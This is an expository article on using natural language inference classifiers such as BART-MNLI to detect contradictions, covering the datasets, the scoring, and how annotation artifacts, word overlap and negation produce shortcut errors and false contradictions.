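# Natural language inference models as contradiction detectors: shortcuts, false contradictions and the limits of zero-shot use

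## What a natural language inference model does with a pair of texts

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of working out what one text implies about the truth of another. The first text, the premise, is assumed to be true. The second, the hypothesis, gets one of three labels: entailment if it follows from the premise, contradiction if it is false when the premise is true, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. Older papers call the task recognising textual entailment. An NLI classifier is a model that takes both texts at once and returns a probability for each label.

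Most people who use these classifiers outside research want the contradiction probability. They use it to compare a claim with the evidence for it, find documents that disagree, or check whether a language model's summary conflicts with its source. Often they run a public model, BART-MNLI, unmodified. How well that works depends a good deal on what counted as a contradiction in the model's training examples.

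### The three labels

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their annotators the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, so the pair is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may not be puppies and the premise has no stick in it. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

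Entailment runs in one direction. "Two dogs are in a field" entails "Animals are outdoors", but the reverse does not hold, because the animals could be cows. Contradiction is logically symmetric, since if A rules out B, then B rules out A. But a classifier takes the two texts in a fixed order, and its contradiction score can change when the order is reversed.

The couch example is also a contradiction only under a looser definition than the strict logical one. In logic, two statements contradict each other only when they cannot both be true, and one pair of dogs can run through a field while another pair sits on a couch. Hardly any two sentences from ordinary writing meet that standard. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (2008), by Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Anna Rafferty and Christopher Manning, therefore proposed a looser definition, under which two texts contradict each other when they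 are extremely unlikely to be true at the same time. In the paper's example, Sally sells a boat to John in one sentence and John sells a boat to Sally in the other. Both could be true if there were two boats, but a reader who found the sentences in two reports of one sale would conclude that somebody had made a mistake. Most contradiction detection uses this looser definition because it is more useful in practice. If one news report describes a man entering a station in a padded jacket and another describes him in light denim, he could have been wearing both, but an editor would still want to know about the discrepancy.

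Deciding what is "extremely unlikely" requires a judgement about how the world usually works. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, includes real-world knowledge in the definition of the task, alongside the meanings of the words. People therefore disagree about what counts as a contradiction. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, a dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia, discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" next to a sentence that describes her as a Colombian singer. Many readers would call that a contradiction, but Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators to choose "not enough info" because a person can hold two citizenships. The same pair can therefore have different correct labels in two datasets, and a classifier learns the convention of the dataset it was trained on.

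### The training sets

Five collections of labelled pairs come up again and again in work on these classifiers.

Bowman and colleagues built SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, using photo captions as premises. About 2,500 crowdworkers saw captions without the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, with the labels in nearly equal shares. Both captions in a pair had to describe the same scene, which helped with the old problem of deciding whether two texts describe the same event. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label, and the four and the original writer all agreed on 58% of these. Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for contradiction and 0.60 for neutral, the lowest of the three labels. The low agreement on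 neutral matters because a contradiction detector has to avoid mistaking neutral pairs for contradictions.

Captions describe visible scenes and contain little about time, belief or obligation. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, or MNLI, which instead takes its premises from ten genres of written and spoken American English, including telephone calls, travel guides, government documents and fiction. The corpus has about 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. Only five of the genres occur in the training set, so researchers can test a model separately on familiar ("matched") and unfamiliar ("mismatched") genres. Premises average 22 words. As in SNLI, a worker wrote one hypothesis for each label. This method leaves annotation artifacts, which are patterns in the wording that reveal the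 label without any inference.

To build the ANLI dataset, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, showed each writer a short passage and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis that a current model would get wrong. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the two later ones. Other people then checked the labels of the hypotheses that had fooled the model. For example, one passage explained that melee weapons are used in hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, and the hypothesis was that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The writer's label was contradiction, but the model predicted entailment. ANLI has 162,865 training pairs, plus 3,200 each for development and testing. After training on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa, a strong model of the period, classified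 90.8% of matched MultiNLI pairs correctly but only 31.1% of ANLI's test pairs, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. The gap is partly due to the test set containing only pairs that had fooled BERT or RoBERTa models, but it still shows how much difficulty the MultiNLI score does not measure.

FEVER began as a fact-checking dataset. Annotators turned sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages into 185,445 short claims, many of which they altered by negating them, swapping a name, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate stage, annotators labelled whether Wikipedia supported each claim, refuted it or did neither. Nie, Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks*, converted the data to NLI form by pairing claims with passages of evidence, so that "supports" becomes entailment, "refutes"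 becomes contradiction and "not enough info" becomes neutral. The copy on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, has 208,346 training pairs. The evidence should be the premise, but the conversion code on Hugging Face puts the claim in the "premise" column and the evidence in the "hypothesis" column, so a model trained on that copy without swapping the columns learns the relation backwards.

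VitaminC comes from edits to Wikipedia. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) collected sentences before and after a revision that changed a fact, and had annotators write claims that one version supports and the other refutes. One edit to an article on hybrid cars changed the number of Priuses sold from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The claim that Toyota sold more than 5 million contradicts the old sentence and follows from the new one, although the two sentences are nearly identical. Real revisions supplied 325,724 pairs, and annotators made another 163,180 by rewriting evidence from FEVER so that it reversed the verdict on a claim. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) found that about 47% of the real revisions change a number. Because the same claim appears with opposite labels, a model cannot get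 both pairs right from the claim alone.

### From two texts to three probabilities

BART-MNLI is the checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) that its developers publish as facebook/bart-large-mnli. It is built on BART, which Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained on 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web pages. They replaced stretches of words with a mask symbol, shuffled the sentences, and trained the network to reconstruct the original text. BART has an encoder, which processes the whole input at once so that each position can use information from every other, and a decoder, which works from left to right. The large version has 12 layers in each and represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of 1,024 numbers.

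The program splits both texts into tokens and joins them into one sequence, premise first, with special tokens marking the boundaries. The encoder processes this sequence, and the decoder then processes it again with access to the encoder's output. Because both texts are in the same sequence, the representation of "couch" in the hypothesis can depend on "field" in the premise. The classifier uses only the decoder's state at the last token, the only position at which a left-to-right decoder has processed the whole sequence. A final linear layer turns the 1,024 numbers in that state into three scores, called logits, one for each label.

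Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. With $z_c$, $z_n$ and $z_e$ as the logits for contradiction, neutral and entailment, the probability of contradiction is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_c} + e^{z_n} + e^{z_e}}$$

and the other two follow the same pattern. Suppose the logits for the dogs and the couch come out at 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 9.41. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.79 for contradiction, 0.18 for neutral and 0.04 for entailment (the rounding accounts for the extra hundredth). Only the differences between logits matter: adding 10 to all three would leave every probability where it was. And the three always share out a total of 1, even for two texts that have nothing to do with each other. Such a pair has no output of its own, so the correct place for it is neutral,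 provided the model has learned to put it there.

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the annotators' label. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which in this example is 0.24 if the annotators chose contradiction and 1.74 if they chose neutral. The model can lower the loss by using any feature of the text that predicts the label, even one unrelated to inference.

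Hugging Face's model card for *bart-large-mnli* lists MultiNLI as the only dataset for this second stage of training, so BART-MNLI did not learn from ANLI's adversarial pairs or VitaminC's near-identical evidence. There is not much left to gain on MultiNLI itself. Lewis and colleagues report that large BART, once trained on MultiNLI, reached 89.9% accuracy on matched genres and 90.1% on mismatched ones, whereas the best baseline of Williams and colleagues reached about 72% in 2017. Williams and colleagues' individual annotators chose the majority label 88.7% of the time, a slightly inflated figure because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority.

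Two small practical details, input length and the order of the outputs, can cause serious errors. Superlinked's *facebook/bart-large-mnli*, a vendor's catalogue page, lists a maximum of 512 tokens, but the configuration file of a copy on Hugging Face allows 1,024 positions, roughly 750 English words, which both texts have to share. The sample code on the model card shortens an overlong pair by cutting only the premise, so a contradiction in the removed text has no effect on the score. BART-MNLI returns contradiction first and entailment last, while SNLI and MultiNLI data usually number entailment first and contradiction last. A program that mixes up the two orders will report every confident entailment as a contradiction.

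### Measuring a contradiction detector

To use the probabilities for detection, one picks a threshold and flags every pair whose contradiction probability lies above it. (Taking whichever label scores highest is a common alternative.) Recall is the share of true contradictions that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that really are contradictions. A strict threshold usually buys precision at the cost of recall, and F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

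$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot earn a good F1 by flagging everything.

A fourth measure, AUROC, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate (the share of non-contradictions that the detector flags) as the threshold varies. Equivalently, it is the probability that a randomly chosen contradiction scores higher than a randomly chosen non-contradiction, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

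Precision and F1 depend on how common contradictions are in the material, as well as on the model. If a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate is given 10,000 pairs, 1% of which are contradictions, it will find 90 of the 100 contradictions. It will also wrongly flag 5% of the other 9,900 pairs, or 495. Only 90 of its 585 flags will be correct, a precision of about 15%.

| Contradictions among the pairs | Correct flags per 10,000 pairs | False alarms per 10,000 pairs | Precision | F1 |
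|---|---|---|---|---|
| one in three | 3,000 | 333 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 0.77 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 0.03 |

The first row roughly matches SNLI and MultiNLI, where workers wrote one contradiction for every premise. The lower rows are closer to a search for conflicts in a set of documents, where nearly all pairs of sentences are compatible or unrelated. The detector is the same in every row, and its AUROC is too if the kinds of pair stay the same. For these error rates, the AUROC would normally be 0.92 or higher. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because at 1% contradictions a program that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, compared with about 95% for this detector.

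If recall stays at 90% and 1% of pairs are contradictions, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct.

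## How training data links single words to the contradiction label

One quick way to write a false caption for SNLI is to deny something, with "nobody", "no" or "not". Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Another way is to say that the people are somewhere else or doing something incompatible with the original caption. Given "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", one worker put them in a living room. Saying that the people are asleep is even easier, because most of the photos show people doing things they can only do awake.

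Each of these sentences contradicts its caption. But when many writers use the same few ideas, "sleeping" appears mostly in false sentences. A model can then lower its training loss by raising the contradiction score whenever the word appears in the hypothesis, regardless of the premise. Correcting labels would not remove this kind of annotation artifact, because the labels are right and the problem is the mix of examples.

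The instructions given to SNLI workers probably strengthened the links between words and labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trace several artifacts to the example of two running dogs that every worker saw. Animals and the outdoors, both mentioned in its entailed sentence, became strong signs of entailment, and purpose clauses like its "to catch a stick" became a sign of neutral. Workers also reused the couch from its contradictory sentence. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found "couch" 477 times in the hypotheses of an SNLI sample, and 81% of those cases were labeled contradiction.

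### Guessing the label without the premise

"A man is sleeping" can be true, false or undecided depending on the premise, so a classifier that receives only the hypothesis should do no better than always choosing the most common label. Two groups tested this in 2018 by training such classifiers, called hypothesis-only baselines. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that represents a text by its words and pairs of adjacent words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used InferSent, a neural network that processes the words in order, with the half that normally handles the premise removed.

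| Dataset | Commonest label | fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | InferSent (Poliak and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched genres | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Newer networks have not changed hypothesis-only accuracy on SNLI much. Proebsting and Poliak got 72% from BERT on their sample, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports 61.6% for ELECTRA-Small, a compact model. MultiNLI hypotheses reveal less about the label than SNLI hypotheses do, perhaps because the dataset's ten genres leave less room for stock answers. Even so, a hypothesis-only model on MultiNLI scores about 20 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common label.

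Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets, and the hypothesis-only model did better than always choosing the most common label on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets in which people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. On SICK and MPE, where people only labelled existing pairs, the model chose the most common label every time. A high score does not always point to an artifact, though. On SPR, a dataset generated from annotations about who did what in a sentence, the model reached 86.6%, against 65.4% for the most common label, partly because it could distinguish a likely statement, "Experts were sentient", from an unlikely one, "The campaign was sentient". That distinction reflects knowledge about the world, which is hard to say of a rule that any sentence about sleeping people is false.

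Who writes the hypotheses also matters. For *IndoNLI*, an Indonesian dataset, Mahendra, Aji and colleagues (2021) had 27 computer science students and five experts, all from the paper's author list, write hypotheses under much the same protocol, except that the experts also had to cover a range of linguistic phenomena. A hypothesis-only model did worse on the experts' sentences, which Mahendra and colleagues take as a sign of fewer artifacts. However, the model was trained only on the students' sentences, so it may have done worse partly because the experts had different writing habits rather than fewer.

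The length of a hypothesis also gives a clue to its label. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, since adding a detail is an easy way to go beyond the premise, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some workers wrote true sentences by deleting words from the premise. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

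Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into the examples that fastText had classified correctly ("easy") and the rest ("hard"), and tested three strong models that received both the premise and the hypothesis. The best model, DIIN, classified 93.4% of the easy SNLI examples correctly but 72.7% of the hard ones. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons. A model that ignored the premise would score far below 72.7% on the hard SNLI pairs, because the wording of their hypotheses tends to suggest the wrong label.

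### How much one word reveals

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word $w$ and a label $c$ occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} = \log \frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}$$

The second form, which is easier to read, divides the label's share of the hypotheses containing the word by its share of all hypotheses. A PMI of zero means that the word doesn't help predict the label, and a negative PMI means that the label is rarer than usual when the word is present.

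Poliak and colleagues counted "Nobody" in 52 SNLI hypotheses, every one of them a contradiction. If there are $N$ hypotheses and a third are contradictions, then, with natural logarithms,

$$\text{PMI}(\text{nobody}, \text{contradiction}) = \ln \frac{52/N}{(52/N) \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

No word can score higher when the three labels are equally common. In Proebsting and Poliak's larger sample, 93% of 592 occurrences were in examples labeled contradiction, which gives a score of 1.03.

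The formula does not depend on how many times a word occurs. "Opposing" occurred five times in Poliak and colleagues' count, always in an entailment, so its PMI with entailment is also 1.10. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to each word-label count, which lowers the PMI less for words with larger counts. "Nobody" then has a count of 152 for contradiction and 100 for each of the other two labels, so contradiction's share falls from 100% to 43% and the PMI to 0.26. The PMI for "opposing" falls to 0.03.

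| Label | Telling words | What the writers seem to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, person, some, at least, various | Replaced a specific thing or an exact number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, popular, first, favorite, most, because | Added a plausible detail or reason that the premise does not mention |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping, naked, cat | Denied the premise, or named something incompatible with it |

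"Cat" is on the list because so many of the photos show dogs. Each of these words contributes little to the 67% accuracy, which comes from many small clues. "Nobody" occurs only 592 times among the 133,629 hypotheses in Proebsting and Poliak's sample, and when they limited a simple classifier to the ten most informative words, it was barely more accurate on SNLI than always guessing the most common label.

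A statistical test can pick up those smaller clues. In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues calculate, for each word and label,

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the label's share among the $n$ occurrences of the word and $p_0$ is one third. "Nobody", with 52 out of 52, gets a $z$ of 10.2, and "opposing", with five out of five, gets 3.2. After the correction for testing 28,000 words at once, a word needs a $z$ of about 5 to count, so "opposing" drops out. A word that occurred 20,000 times and had the label contradiction in 36% of cases would get 8.0, although its PMI is only 0.08. Gardner and colleagues found many such words in SNLI. The two with the highest $z$ for neutral were "for" and "to", which no one would have picked out by reading the examples.

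### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models can now write this kind of data far more cheaply than crowdworkers. To test whether this would remove the artifacts, Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B a slightly changed version of the SNLI workers' instructions and had them write hypotheses for a third of the training premises. BERT then predicted the correct label from the hypothesis alone in 86% to 96% of cases, depending on which model wrote the hypotheses.

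The models repeat phrases much more than people do. For the two hikers, GPT-4 wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool", and it used the same phrase with other subjects more than 10,000 times. Roughly a third of its contradictions mention swimming. Mistral's contradictions have people sitting on a bench about as often. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, so bad labels don't explain the repetition.

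Some of these habits also appear in human writing. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on the human sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences and 72% on new ones by people. The experiment used models from 2023, one set of instructions and no filtering afterwards, so it does not rule out better results from newer models or more varied prompts. It is still worth running a hypothesis-only baseline on data generated this way before training on it.

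### Which correlations are spurious

Gardner and colleagues argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, not just obvious cases such as "sleeping" and contradiction. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature of the input changes the probabilities of the labels by itself. Their example is the word "amazing" in a film review. It usually goes with praise, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and works out the verdict from how the words combine. On this view, a model that relies on "amazing" alone has learned how reviewers tend to write rather than what the review means.

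They back this up with a simple model of how biased data comes about. Suppose there are two labels, and that a word occurs equally often with each in an unbiased source. A writer draws examples from this source but throws away a fraction $r$ of those that combine the word with the label that feels wrong for it. Of the remaining examples with the word, the favoured label's share is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

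If writers discard half of the awkward examples, the share rises from 50% to 67%. The formula does not include the number of examples, so collecting more data in the same way does not change the bias and only makes it easier to detect. Adding annotators helps if their biases differ, but not if they have all read the same instructions.

The main objection is that this definition does not separate harmless correlations from harmful ones. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a collection whose reviewers happen to like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with a positive label. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. Only the correlation with "pizza" is likely to disappear with a different group of reviewers. A word can also matter without correlating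 with the label. If "not" were equally common in positive and negative reviews, it would be useless on its own for predicting the label, yet deleting it would still reverse the meaning of a sentence. Eisenstein also shows, with a small artificial grammar, that a collection satisfies Gardner and colleagues' condition only if several frequencies balance exactly, which almost never happens in real text. Almost every word is spurious by their definition, so someone who knows the task still has to decide which correlations matter.

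*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are necessary for a label, in that replacing them tends to change it, from features that are sufficient to produce it. Deleting "not" from a contradictory hypothesis often removes the contradiction, so a good detector has to take the word into account. But "not" is far from sufficient for contradiction, because many negative sentences are consistent with their premise. A model takes a harmful shortcut when it treats "not" as evidence of contradiction without checking what the word negates.

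Eisenstein's objection seems right for anyone building a detector, and attempts to clean up the data support it. Gururangan and colleagues note that if one deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed examples, which is a new artifact. Deleting the easy entailments would also remove real knowledge, such as that a dog is an animal. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) makes the more general point that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data, while too much removes meaningful signal. Gardner and colleagues' test is still useful for listing words that may be shortcuts.

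### Whether trained models rely on these words

An artifact in the data is harmful only if the trained model uses it. To test whether a model does, Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI-trained ALBERT model, a small relative of BERT, a single word as one text and left the other empty. The model's contradiction probability was on average 12.5 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly tied to contradiction than for the 50 least tied to it. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and that a model may treat the words differently in a full sentence.

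Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue that researchers had read too much into the hypothesis-only scores. A model that can use shortcuts to get most SNLI labels right without the premise may still use the premise when it is given one. Their own RoBERTa scored 70% with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both texts.

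To test this, they took SNLI examples whose label a simple model had predicted correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or from a bag of words, and rewrote only the premise so that a different label became correct. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the girl's ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. They made 50 examples for each of the six possible changes of label.

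| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy on the new label |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |

The average is 73%, against 16% for a bag-of-words model that also received both texts, so RoBERTa clearly used the premise, though not always enough. The second row matters most for false contradictions because its hypotheses are worded like contradictions but the premise neither supports nor contradicts them. RoBERTa got about 11 of these 50 wrong. With so few examples, each figure could easily be off by ten points. Srikanth and Rudinger also accept that models fail on challenge sets built around a particular shortcut. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023),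 a follow-up covering more tasks and datasets, found that models given the full input may still rely on part of it, depending on the task and the data.

The most detailed test so far is *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026), which automates both the search for suspicious patterns in MultiNLI and the check on whether a model uses them. GPT-4o first reads batches from a sample of 5,000 pairs, without the labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair, so that matches can be counted exactly. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code. Removing faulty and duplicate proposals left 172 of the original 625. Ravuru and Srivastava then tested statistically which patterns occur unusually often with one label, repeated the test on held-out pairs, and kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.

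To test whether BERT and RoBERTa rely on a pattern, GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The Python code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told the expected label. A pattern counts as one that the model uses if the model's probability for the associated label then falls by more than three points on average and the fall is statistically significant. Eight of the ten patterns are below. The odds ratio divides the odds of the label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent.

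| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average fall in the label's probability | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 points | yes | yes |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter text | Entailment | 3.2 | 13.2 points | yes | yes |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | 11.4 points | yes | yes |
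| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 points | yes | yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one text | Contradiction | 5.6 | 8.6 points | yes | yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | yes | yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 points | yes | no |
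| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | not confirmed | not confirmed |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. The three that only BERT used are all signs of contradiction, so RoBERTa, the stronger model, relied on fewer negation shortcuts but still relied on shared words. The pattern in the last row has the strongest link to its label, yet the test did not show that either model used it. With only 27 rewritten pairs, the test was too small to show that the models ignore it. Film reviews provide clearer evidence that a model may not rely on words that correlate with a label. Words such as "excellent" predict a review's label well, but when GPT-4o removed them and kept the reviewer's opinion, BERT's predictions moved by less than one point on average.

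The 7.9-point figure for negation is an upper limit for the effect of negation words alone, because several patterns often occur in the same pair and GPT-4o removes them together. The rewriting may also have changed some labels. A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 rewritten MultiNLI pairs had kept their label and that the other five were borderline, such as a "never" softened to "rarely". If a tenth of the contradictions became neutral and the model correctly labelled them neutral, that alone could lower the average by several points. The effects of shared words are larger and less open to this doubt.

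Negation words occur in 32% of MultiNLI's contradictory hypotheses, and 53% of the hypotheses that contain one are contradictions. That is well above the third expected by chance, but if a detector flagged every negative hypothesis in this training data, nearly half its flags would be wrong. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test BART-MNLI, which is larger than either of their models but was trained on the same pairs. In a model that also uses the premise, a word that raises the contradiction score by a few points makes no difference to a pair that already scores 0.99, but it can decide the outcome for a pair near the threshold.

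## Errors caused by word overlap and negation

Two of the shortcuts that Ravuru and Srivastava measured in MultiNLI are that shared words raise the entailment score and that negation words raise the contradiction score. For example, "The committee approved the budget" and "The committee rejected the budget" differ by only one word, so a model that relies on overlap may label the pair entailment and miss the conflict. "The bridge opened on schedule" and "There were no delays to the opening of the bridge" agree, but the "no" may be enough for a model to flag them as a contradiction. The first error lowers a detector's recall and the second lowers its precision.

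Most of the tests that demonstrated these errors date from 2018 and 2019. They are challenge sets, built so that a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Shared words and false entailment

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the best known of these test sets. HANS tests whether a model relies on three rules of thumb that it could have learned from MultiNLI.

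| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise entails anything made of its own words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence: it entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: it entails any complete phrase or clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

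All three rules work well on the training data. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs in which the overlap rule gives the right answer and 261 in which it fails. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut, that a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis means contradiction, and still use the overlap rule for everything else. That leaves 128 of the 392,702 training pairs from which the model could learn that the arrangement of the words matters.

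For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, then filled each template in 1,000 ways, for a total of 30,000 pairs. They chose the nouns and verbs so that any of the people could plausibly do any of the actions, and a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd. They then tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four labelled nearly every pair entailment, so they were right on almost all of the entailed pairs, but their accuracy on the rest was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing.

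BERT did somewhat better than the other models on certain templates. It rejected the inference from "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" to "The actor saw the doctor" 39% of the time. It rejected 0% of inferences that swapped the subject and object, such as from "The judge called the lawyer" to "The lawyer called the judge". De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning count a pair of exactly this form as a contradiction, in which one report says Sally sold a boat to John and the other says John sold a boat to Sally.

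HANS does not measure how many contradictions a model finds, because it has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction because their pairs often fall between the two. Given "The judge helped the actor," the sentence "The actor helped the judge" is neutral because both could be true, but many readers would take the first to imply that the second is false. A model that labels every non-entailed pair neutral therefore gets the same perfect score on those pairs as a model that labels them all contradiction, even though only the second would flag any conflicts. HANS does set an upper limit on how many of these pairs a model labels contradiction. If it labels 90% of them entailment, it can label at most 10% contradiction. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), which tests a Llama 2 model on HANS, also counts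 neutral and contradiction as the same answer.

BERT still fails in this way with ordinary training. In Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 experiments, it scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS. The spread was 0.2 points on MultiNLI and 9.8 on the HANS pairs, so two models with nearly the same MultiNLI score can differ a good deal on HANS.

New datasets can contain the same cue. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, predicts the labels from word overlap alone, choosing entailment for the highest overlap, contradiction for the middle and neutral for the lowest. This method got a weighted F1 of 57% on the unfiltered data. Filtering lowered the score to 54% on the normal test set and 40% on the hard one.

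### Contradictions that depend on one word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, built a test set closer to a contradiction detector's task. They took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase, for example changing a man holding a saxophone to a man holding an electric guitar. Every replacement word also occurs in the SNLI training data. Three crowdworkers checked each pair, assuming, as SNLI does, that both sentences describe the same event. Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral.

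Glockner and colleagues estimate that people are 94% accurate on these pairs and 88% accurate on SNLI's own, but the models of the time did much worse on these pairs than on SNLI's.

| Model | SNLI test set | Replaced words | Replaced words, with MultiNLI added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 65.8% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 74.9% |

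The errors follow the training data closely. ESIM, a network that reads the words in order and aligns the two sentences, got 96% of the colour pairs right, but 25% of the countries, 21% of the ordinal numbers and 3% of the planets. Photo captions often mention colours and rarely mention planets. ESIM's accuracy rose with the number of training contradictions that had the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis. It was 40% with no such examples, 71% with one to four, 91% with five to nine, and 98.5% with a hundred or more. This suggests that ESIM learned which words exclude each other largely one pair at a time. When it had not learned a pair, it tended to predict entailment because the sentences overlapped, which also explains why it scored 99.7% on synonyms.

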